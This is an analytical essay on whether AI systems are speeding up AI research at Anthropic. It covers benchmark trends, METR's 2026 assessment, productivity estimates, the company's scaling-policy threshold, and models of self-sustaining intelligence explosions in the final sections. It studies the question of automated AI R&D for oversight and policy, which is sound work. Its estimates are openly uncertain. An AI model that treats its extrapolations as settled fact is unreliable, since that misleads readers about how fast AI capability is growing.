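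Anthropic itself credited human research. The people involved told the company in interviews that the main advances had not relied significantly on the AI models then available. Anthropic describes this as its most direct evidence and the evidence it is least able to show the public, though it gave outside reviewers more detail. It also followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself, and found the contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

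The order of events is a stronger argument because outsiders can check it. Any AI assistance that sped up the work on Mythos Preview came from earlier models. Todd reports that in February, the median estimate among Anthropic's researchers was that Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity. The average estimate for Mythos Preview was about a fourfold gain, but most of its help came too late to affect its own score. Anthropic calculates that even a gain of that size would less than double the overall pace, partly because computing power also limits research. Todd thinks the earlier models' help was too small to explain the jump, and I agree, since much of what they could have contributed was already in the old trend.

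The next models fit a one-off jump better than a steeper slope. In the June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model was about as far above the old line as Mythos Preview had been, and concluded that progress was not accelerating further. In July Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1, the highest AECI value so far, but its lead over Mythos 5, which scored 161.3, was well within the margin of error. If Mythos Preview was at 159 in April, a one-off jump followed by the old pace predicts a frontier of about 163 when Opus 5 came out, while a doubled pace predicts 167. Opus 5's score is much closer to 163, although its interval, 158.0 to 167.3, just includes 167.

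Size alone does not easily explain Opus 5. It was the first Opus model above the old trend, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* places it on the higher Mythos line even though it cost half as much. Anthropic may have enlarged the Opus models or found a way to get the same ability from a cheaper one. Faster research could also have improved the smaller models, as predicted in the table. But in that case Anthropic's best score should also have kept rising further above the old line, and by July it had not. On Epoch's scale, Opus 5 was less than two points above the extended line for Claude models.

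### Scoring the indicators

Todd named five things to watch over the following three months: Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon, the ECI scores of the next one or two major models, Anthropic's revenue, better estimates of uplift, and the price of computing power. He wrote the list before the results came in, which makes it a fairer test than choosing the evidence afterwards.

The horizon result was lower than Todd expected but still above trend. He expected about 6 hours, which he counted as six months of progress in two months. *Predicting Time Horizon*, by a statistical consultant, forecast 5.5 hours by fitting a straight line between AECI scores and the logarithm of METR's earlier horizons. METR then measured 3 hours 6 minutes on an early version of the model, lower than the four hours Naam gives.

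Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes, so the horizon still grew 2.7-fold in about two months. At the usual rate of one doubling every three to four months, that growth would take four to six months. The comparison probably overstates the speed-up a little because Opus 4.6 was on or slightly below trend at 80% reliability. The consultant's forecasts imply a smaller lead over the trend. He predicted 2.6 hours for Opus 4.7 and 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview, two models whose AECI scores were about 4.5 points apart. On that scale, a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes corresponds to a model about 2.4 points above the old line, which is two months ahead of trend instead of five. The final version of Mythos Preview may have done better than the one METR tested.

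The 50% horizon can't settle the question. The forecast was 40 hours, but METR's test suite had too few long tasks for a precise estimate, so METR reported only "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

The next major models were close to trend on the ECI. Two of them, GPT-5.5 Pro (released on 23 April) and Claude Fable 5 (released on 9 June), set records in the three months after Todd's essay. They scored 2.3 and 1.4 points above the earlier table's industry line, which I fitted without them. The line falls within both models' 90% intervals, so neither clearly departs from the industry's trend. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, was about a point below the line. The ECI is therefore evidence against an industry-wide acceleration in the spring of 2026. The later records that were further above trend came in September and November, after Todd's three months.

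Revenue is harder to use. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total revenue grew faster as Anthropic's share increased. Todd wanted to know whether Anthropic would keep growing tenfold once it could no longer take customers from OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, an annualised rate of 81 times. If growth then fell to 3.5 times a year, revenue would still end the year 7.7 times higher than it started. It would be hard to tell such a sharp slowdown from the old tenfold trend using annual figures, so quarterly figures are needed.

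Revenue is also weak evidence about the cause. Customers may spend more because the models have become more useful, because more businesses have learned to use them, or because Anthropic has more computing power to sell. All three could happen without AI having sped up research.

The price of computing power has a similar weakness. It had historically fallen by about 30% a year, but in the four months before Todd's essay it rose by 30%, leaving it about 46% above the old trend. Todd reasons that an AI worker as good as a person would be worth about $50 an hour, while an H100, a common AI chip, rents for about $2 an hour and can run about ten GPT-5-level workers, so companies would bid up the price of chips if the models became good enough. The 30% rise is tiny compared with the one this implies, and it could come from the popularity of existing coding tools or from a shortage of chips. A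 further rise could have the same causes, so it would not show that progress had accelerated.

For better estimates of uplift, the most relevant new source is METR's assessment of Anthropic in October, which used the company's internal records.

### Eight months in two, and a doubling every month

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* takes its title from the highest slope ratio, since two months at 4.28 times the old pace is equivalent to 8.6 months. The estimated jump in scores is smaller. On Anthropic's original chart, Mythos Preview appears to be about 8 points above Opus 4.6, or six months of progress at the old rate, while a slope of 67.4 points a year would give 11 points in two months. The author noticed the mismatch and wondered whether he had misread the chart. Alternatively, Anthropic's fitted line may have passed below Opus 4.6, which would make the later slope steeper than the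 gap between the two models would imply.

The analysis then extrapolates the new pace. It applies a ratio of about 3, near the middle of Anthropic's range, to METR's 50% horizon, so a horizon that had been doubling every three months would now double every month. The starting point is based on the highest ratio, which gives 2.86 doublings between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and raises the horizon from 12 hours to 87. Seven more doublings would bring it to 11,136 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, by the end of 2026. By mid-2027, the models could handle tasks that take a person 300 years.

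The author did not expect this to happen. He warned against trusting an extrapolation from so little data too much, and concluded that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. He still thought the extrapolation was worthwhile because it shows what a lasting change of that size would mean.

The analysis's weakest step is its choice of ratio. Anthropic got its range by placing the breakpoint at different models, so the range doesn't show which future growth rates are likely, and there is no particular reason to use its midpoint. Every ratio in the range also depends heavily on Mythos Preview's score. The method then turns small changes in its inputs into much larger changes in the result. For example, the analysis counts seven months between the announcement and the end of the year, but there were almost nine. Correcting this raises the final horizon from five years of work to nearly nineteen.

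The scenario also failed its first check. If the horizon had doubled every month from 87 hours in April, it would have reached about 65 working weeks by early September. GPT-6 Astra came out then, and its horizon on METR's longer suite was reportedly about one working week, less than half the 87 hours that the analysis had assigned to Mythos Preview.

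## Inside one developer: METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic

The scores Anthropic had published by July 2026 were consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old pace. In November, METR reached a different conclusion because its staff had also seen scores for models Anthropic had not released. They judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI had probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders can check only part of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

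### What METR could see

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their combined effort equalled that of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

METR published a summary of the material it received, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. It included:

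- Benchmark scores and AECI values for internal models, with sample tasks.
- Records of how efficient each stage of training had become and how much computing power it used.
- Staff numbers, and which people had contributed to which advances.
- Counts of code written, spending on AI agents, and surveys of how much AI helped each team.
- About 15 interviews with key staff.

According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews left out some topics for the same reason. Two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data and giving METR feedback. METR drew its own conclusions, but largely from figures that Anthropic had produced.

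### Nearly double, with wide margins

METR's main benchmark result is that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). If the old rate was about 14 points a year, as it was for Claude models on Epoch's scale, the new rate is about 27.

Other ways of doing the calculation give quite different answers:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
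| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's main AECI analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same analysis with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval leaves out much of the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score. METR also had to assume how task difficulty is distributed, and its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on that assumption. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Lewis made the same objection to the ECI, that benchmark scores rank models but do not determine how far apart they are. All of METR's alternatives showed some acceleration, so the benchmarks are fairly good evidence that Anthropic sped up, but much weaker evidence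 that its pace doubled, since a ratio of 1.1 would be hard to notice.

METR's overall judgement also draws on the interviews and the internal records. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment shared this judgement, but some disagreed. It applies to well-specified tasks, and METR is less certain about broader, vaguer ones.

The result was larger than METR had expected. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, gives a German translation of METR's explanation of why a clear acceleration would be surprising. Research brings diminishing returns and progress depends on growth in computing power, so some other input would probably have to grow remarkably fast to speed up overall progress. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

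### What the unreleased models added

Anthropic trained three of the unreleased models while METR was preparing or carrying out its assessment. The Indian Express gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training runs finished in July, August to September, and September to October. METR also lists a model from 2022 that Anthropic never released.

METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card because it includes the new unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The difference is small compared with the width of the interval. The unreleased models mattered more for judging the shape of the curve, because the latest scores are the best test of whether there was a single jump or a steeper slope.

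A rough calculation on Epoch's scale shows how much a few months matter. It starts from the trend line for record-setting Claude models, which rises 14.3 points a year, and considers two alternatives. In one, the line jumps 5 points in April 2026 and then rises at the old pace. In the other, it becomes 1.9 times as steep from mid-October 2025.

| Date | Old pace | Jump, then old pace | Steeper slope | Best known Claude score |
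|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 156 | 161 | 162 | 159 to 161 (Mythos Preview, estimated) |
| July 2026 | 160 | 165 | 170 | 162.5 (Fable 5) |
| November 2026 | 164 | 169 | 178 | 174 (Fable 5.2) |

Nobody could have told the two explanations apart in April, but in July the public scores clearly favoured the jump. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released four days after METR published its assessment, scored about midway between what the two explanations predicted. With that score, Anthropic had gained about 25 points in thirteen months, compared with 15 at the old pace, so the public index alone now implies a speed-up of about 1.65. But one model's score is uncertain by several points, and Epoch had just changed its method.

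The three unreleased models fill the gap between July and November. Mowshowitz thinks they rule out a single jump. Brinsa says, more cautiously, that they make a lasting change in the trend more plausible than a one-off jump. Brinsa's claim is easier to defend, because three models in about four months could also reflect a second jump. If Anthropic found one large improvement in the spring and another in the summer, a line through the scores would look steeper even though the pace between jumps had not changed. Frequent jumps would still amount to faster progress, but two are too few to show that more will follow.

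Unreleased models also have no release date, so METR placed models on the chart by the day they became available to most Anthropic employees, a date that released models have too. Mixing public and internal release dates would create a false acceleration. Suppose Anthropic gains a steady 14 points a year and staff always get a model two months before the public. If a chart dates one model by its public release and the next year's model by its internal release, the 14 points appear to take only ten months. The chart would then show a gain of about 17 points a year, which is 1.2 times the true rate.

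How a company runs a test can also affect the score, since models usually do better when they can use more computing power on each task. METR could check for this effect because it had records of how much computing power the agents used on the internal tasks. Outsiders can see the unreleased models on METR's chart but cannot test them.

### Fast now, or slow before?

A speed-up is a ratio, so it can be large because the earlier rate was low. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal rate was 17 points a year instead of 14, a current rate of 27 would be 1.6 times as fast.

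The comparison with other developers makes this a serious possibility. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the later rise would be a correction rather than progress. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more heavily for benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case including them would distort the result and 1.9 would be the better figure for Anthropic.

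Catching up probably also explains some of the difference. If four of the 27 points Anthropic gained in a year came from closing the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and the industry's line, the other 23 would be 1.6 times the old rate. Anthropic did improve faster while it was catching up, but it could not keep gaining points this way after reaching the industry's line.

Public scores show a smaller speed-up for the industry than for Anthropic. The top ECI score rose 24 points in the fifteen months from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, or about 19 points a year. That is 1.3 times the rate in the year before GPT-5, but the estimate depends on a single high score, that of Fable 5.2.

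METR gives two further reasons why it may have overestimated the acceleration. First, it may have underestimated the contribution of causes other than AI, though this concerns the explanation for the acceleration more than its speed. Second, the AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers a program or marking scheme can check. Progress may have been faster on these tasks than on others, as the poor results on METR's open-ended tasks suggest.

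METR's figure may also be too low, for three reasons. Some of the growth rates it studied had recently risen further. Anthropic may automate more research tasks, which would speed up progress again. The AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effects in the real world. The first reason matters most for a test of take-off, because if the rates are still rising, an average over the past year would be out of date.

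### How much of it was AI?

To find what caused the speed-up, METR first examined the most obvious rival explanation, the computing power that Anthropic uses to train its models. Anthropic had been using more of it all along, so the line could only get steeper from this cause if that growth had accelerated. METR saw Anthropic's figures for several areas of training and is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

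That leaves better methods, and whatever allowed Anthropic to find them faster. The company might have hired more researchers, used AI to make existing researchers more productive, given them more computing power for experiments, or had good luck. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has exactly doubled, then without AI's help Anthropic would still be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before.

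The 80% figure is a subjective estimate for October 2026, and METR stresses how uncertain it is. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed.

A shift towards AI during the year fits the order of events. Most of Mythos Preview's help came too late to affect its own score. But Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview, and later Mythos 5, for months while they developed the models that finished training between July and October. Any effect of AI assistance on the scores should have appeared first in those models. That makes METR's explanation plausible, although larger teams and new training methods could have produced better models in the same months.

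Anthropic's staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from people working with AI. AI systems were not yet running the research, although there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, gave a similar account in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He understood METR to have concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to know by how much.

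### Twelve times as productive?

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, they voted with emoji reactions on how much AI helped them. In October they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This was double the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express.

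Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code, and AI makes her coding 12 times faster. If her meetings, reading and decisions take as long as before, she works 1.8 times as fast overall. She may still have to wait for a training run before she learns whether an idea worked.

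Extra experiments can also make people feel more productive than they are. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more because of AI. The skipped experiments were presumably the less promising ones, so running ten times as many experiments would lead to fewer than ten times as many discoveries.

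The doubts began with an earlier claim of a smaller, fourfold gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks whether Anthropic would happily swap its AI tools for employees who did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. Its author thought it very unlikely that AI was worth that much. For the October polls, the same comparison would have every employee doing 12 hours of work in each hour.

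Counts of code are less subjective, but they are no easier to convert into a measure of research output. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025 and that code has not become more verbose. Others at METR disagreed. If AI writes longer code for the same task, or code for tasks nobody would otherwise have bothered to do, the true gain would be smaller.

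METR says only that the interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. This is a modest claim, because answers this vague would also be consistent with many other figures.

### Computing power for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute researchers use to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that growth in this research compute reduces AI's share of the speed-up to less than half.

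The argument starts from an incentive. If AI lets researchers produce twice as many ideas, many of the ideas will sit in a queue unless the company also buys more computing power to test them. Anthropic would therefore have good reason to expand the two together. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt, in which $S$ is the pace of software progress, $L$ is research labour from people and AI, and $C$ is research compute:

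$$S \propto L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

The pace doubles if both inputs become twice as large as they would have been on the old trend. If AI had doubled the labour but Anthropic had added no computing power, the pace would have risen only to $2^{0.55}$, or 1.46, times the old rate. By this measure, AI explains 46% of the increase.

But the share depends on which input is added first. Doubling only the computing power would raise the pace to 1.37. Adding the AI labour would then raise it to 2, which is 63% of the total increase. Each input makes the other more useful, so part of the gain comes from combining them, and there is no unique way to divide that part between them. One could also argue that AI deserves credit for some of the extra computing power, if Anthropic bought it because AI had produced so many ideas worth testing.

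Tadepalli's correction still matters for policy. Tadepalli concludes that if much of the speed-up needs extra computing power for experiments, a government could slow it by restricting that computing power. The correction also matters for interpreting METR's 80%. Under the formula, AI could raise the pace to 1.8 times the old rate without extra research compute only if it made research labour about 2.9 times as productive. That is more than the minimum Kwa inferred from the code and far less than the twelvefold gain in the polls. A real twelvefold gain would raise the pace almost fourfold, above the top of METR's interval.

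### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold has two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The second is that the doubling is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

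In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR noted in the full review that much of the other evidence, including Anthropic's internal tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration, was not public.

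The next risk report, in August, had a different weakness. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, which METR read, the company's central estimate was only just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered an overall speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, Brinsa reports, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

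A gap of 0.03 is far smaller than the error in any of these measurements. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as the main assessment. In the review, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

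In September, Anthropic still did not find that AI had caused a sustained doubling. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5. The card also included a short evaluation by METR (2026), which asked whether the new model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR did not try to establish whether the company had crossed any particular threshold. The later assessment is much better evidence about the pace of research because METR had eleven weeks and internal records.

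By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The statement appeared in the document it had to file before selling shares to the public. After reading METR's public assessment, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

If METR's best guesses are right, Cotra's conclusion follows, but only on some readings of the policy. METR's baseline was Anthropic's average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. The relevant ratio would be below 2 if Anthropic progressed faster during a long enough part of that period, or if the whole period was unusually slow. The reading also matters for METR's 80% figure, because if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone has raised the pace to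 1.8 times the old rate. A strict reader would say that AI has not doubled the pace, while a lenient one would say that the pace has doubled and AI is plausibly the main reason.

The word "expect" makes the threshold easier to meet. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this finding and had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times. A company that already measures about a doubling and expects further automation would find it hard to argue that it expects less. Cotra's "already" and Anthropic's "imminently" are too close to tell apart with the available measurements.

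### The redactions

METR submitted about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, and it could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

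McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster." That is a reasonable argument for withholding a new training method, which a rival could copy. It is a weaker argument for withholding a figure such as the growth of research compute, which would help outsiders test the 80% and give a rival much less to copy. Outsiders can't tell how much of each kind of information Anthropic removed without seeing the redacted pages.

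The redactions limit outside checks on the causes of AI progress more than checks on its speed. Anyone can compare METR's chart with Epoch's public scores, and Fable 5.2 has already provided a partial check. Attributing the progress to AI, however, depends on compute records, staff numbers and internal analyses that outsiders cannot see. METR concedes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR would like.

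METR's estimate of about 2 suggests that the hidden evidence pointed to a speed-up at least that large. Someone who expected little acceleration and then saw an imprecise estimate of 1.9 would normally settle on a figure somewhat below 1.9. Mowshowitz also thinks there is a stronger case than the AECI analysis, which he takes to be the one METR was allowed to make in public. He had expected the main result and was surprised that METR had not. He endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment.

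Brinsa is more concerned about the delay. An internal model can help build its successor before anyone outside the company knows the model exists, so outsiders can't respond to an advance until it is disclosed. METR's assessment shortened this delay for one company by describing models that had finished training only weeks earlier. On the day METR published it, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood against its threshold.

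## Is the feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself?

The feedback loop may be too weak to sustain itself even if Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, as METR estimates, and AI caused most of the increase. AI research gets harder as it advances, and developers have kept up a steady pace only by adding researchers and chips every year, so a one-off gain in productivity wears off.

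A simplified calculation shows how quickly the effect of a one-time productivity gain fades. Suppose a company's research effort triples every year and the quality of its software is proportional to its total research effort to date, so the software also becomes about three times as good every year. If an AI system suddenly doubles everyone's productivity, progress is twice as fast at first. A year later it is only 1.2 times as fast as before, and after two years 1.06 times, although everyone is still twice as productive. To keep the pace doubled, research effort including the gains from AI would have to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold, so the productivity multiplier from AI would have to triple every year.

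A self-sustaining loop would produce enough of this growth by itself, even if the company hired nobody and bought no chips.

### Above and below the threshold

Forethought's 2025 paper on software intelligence explosions reduces the question to one number, the return to research, which is the number of times software doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. Software counts as doubled when the same hardware can do twice as much intellectual work. If AI does all the research, each doubling of software takes less time than the last when the return is above 1, more time when it is below 1, and the same time when it is exactly 1, which is exponential growth.

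The paper illustrates this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, researchers know how to run the AI on half the hardware, so the company can run two copies. The table continues the example for two rates at which ideas get harder to find, with each doubling taking either three times or one and a half times as many papers as the last.

| Doubling | Copies at work | Papers needed (tripling) | Time | Papers needed (rising by half) | Time |
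|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 months | 6.8 | 0.8 months |

Research gets harder in both cases, while the number of copies doubles at each step. Doubling is too slow when the work triples, as in the slowing case, but more than enough when the work rises by half, as in the accelerating case. The long-run return is about 0.6 in the slowing case and 1.7 in the accelerating one. In the accelerating case, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, though physical limits would intervene before then.

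A loop below the threshold can still produce fast progress for a while. If the first doubling takes a month and the return is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Software would still improve 32-fold in ten months, which Forethought thinks may be similar to a year of current progress with hardware growth included. With a return of 3, the first few weeks would look much the same, but each doubling would take only 63% as long as the last, and the simple model has software improving without limit in less than three months.

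Estimates of the return from past data are close to the threshold. Forethought cites an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate for computer chess is 0.8. These estimates count only gains in efficiency, so Forethought adjusts them upwards for new abilities and for improvements made after a model's main training run. Its best guess is between 1 and 4, before allowing for a shortage of computing power.

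### When the experiments run out

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a software intelligence explosion by definition gets no new hardware. Suppose every paper in the example needs one experiment, and the hardware can run only two experiments a month. The first two doublings of the accelerating case are unchanged. The company then has four copies of the AI, but they can still finish only two papers a month. The third doubling takes 2.3 months instead of 1.1, the fourth takes 3.4, and the fifth takes 5. The loop has stopped accelerating, even though the AI needs less and less computing power to run and new ideas are no harder to find.

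A softer limit can have the same effect. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling research labour while computing power stays fixed multiplies research output by only 1.46. If that formula holds, the return has to exceed about 1.8 for the loop to sustain itself, so the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition would no longer be enough.

The main reply is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If every doubling of efficiency halves that requirement, the same hardware can run twice as many experiments, and the bottleneck disappears. Forethought adds that researchers could learn more from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers could also catch design errors before an experiment starts and stop it once the result is clear.

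How much this helps depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the best models. If researchers must test an idea near full scale before adopting it, cheaper training mostly leads to larger tests. Past progress may also have depended on growing hardware because each increase in scale gave researchers new easy improvements to find. With these problems in mind, Forethought lowers its best guess for the return to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes both a fizzle and an explosion.

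Training time is a separate limit, but Forethought argues that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. After a 30-fold gain, for example, a company could train a model in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for making it more capable. If training can't keep getting shorter, progress may still be faster than exponential. Suppose each generation takes two months, and successive generations improve on their immediate predecessors by factors of 2, 4 and 8. Growth would speed up without reaching infinity in finite time. In a 2026 paper on the dynamics of intelligence explosions, Forethought argues that researchers have neglected this middle possibility, and that runaway growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest.

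### How much faster does a faster researcher make a company?

The same limit on experiments explains why a large gain in researchers' productivity produces a smaller gain in the company's overall progress. Todd, following Greenblatt, estimates that if researchers become 1.6 times as productive, overall progress becomes about 1.2 times as fast. With the exponent of 0.55 on labour, the result would be 1.3. Todd's figure implies an exponent of about 0.39, which gives labour even less weight relative to other inputs.

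Kwa starts instead from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merge each day. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. In the simplest version of his model, research output is the square root of code output times the square root of everything else. Eight times as much code then makes a researcher $\sqrt{8}\approx2.83$ times as productive.

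This result hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work:

| Code as a substitute for other work | Implied speed-up in coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderate | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 |
| Good | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers have little use for more of it and shift their time elsewhere. They would then produce eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would also free much more of their time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of the day on it, so a smaller speed-up explains the same output. These effects nearly cancel because the increase happens to be close to eightfold.

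The calculation relies on two doubtful assumptions, that a line of code is equally valuable before and after AI and that researchers divide their time in the way that most helps research. Kwa considers a version in which AI mainly speeds up less important code, which lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, the range falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. The 1.83 figure comes from only ten developers in an earlier METR trial. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5.

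A METR colleague who read a draft thought Kwa had put too much weight on one measure. If AI code is one and a half times as long, and half of it has almost no value, Anthropic's staff produce only about 2.7 times as much useful code. Under Kwa's formula, they would then be 1.6 times as productive, the same as Todd's starting figure.

Kwa has a good reply to the objection that AI inflates code output by writing verbose code. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of the code, and then rose to 5.8 and 8 times. Later models don't seem to be much more verbose, so verbosity cannot explain most of that rise. The reply is weaker against the objection that some of the extra code has little value, such as the extra tools and checks Kwa has seen people produce at METR.

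The dispute looks smaller when both figures are converted into overall progress. With an exponent of 0.55, an uplift of 1.6 makes progress 1.3 times as fast, and an uplift of 2.83 makes it 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa still finds 1.77 alarming because computing power is growing at the same time.

Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how much *more* AI helps after each further improvement. Uplift measured at a single date can't show this, however large the uplift is.

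### Nine per cent against fifteen

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure exactly this. In their model, researchers and AI systems together improve the algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to the research effort. The loop is as strong as the product of its links:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times \varepsilon_{R,C}\times \varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

The return to research, $g_A/g_R$, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort includes human researchers, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the proportional rise in research effort when a model gains one ECI point. The last term, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, measures how much ECI scores rise as algorithms improve. It is about 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

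The team assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both tripled every year, which makes the return to research 1. The loop then sustains itself if each ECI point raises research productivity by at least $1/6.5$, or about 15%. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, the team estimated that the gain has been around 9% per point since the first coding agents appeared.

If each point raises research effort by 15%, the 4.5 points from a doubling of efficiency would roughly double research effort, just enough to achieve the next doubling in the same time. At 9% per point, research effort would rise only 1.5-fold, and with staff and hardware fixed, each doubling would take about a third longer than the last. The feedback loop would then slow down, but it would not be far short of sustaining itself, and Cunningham and colleagues say the gain per point has been rising.

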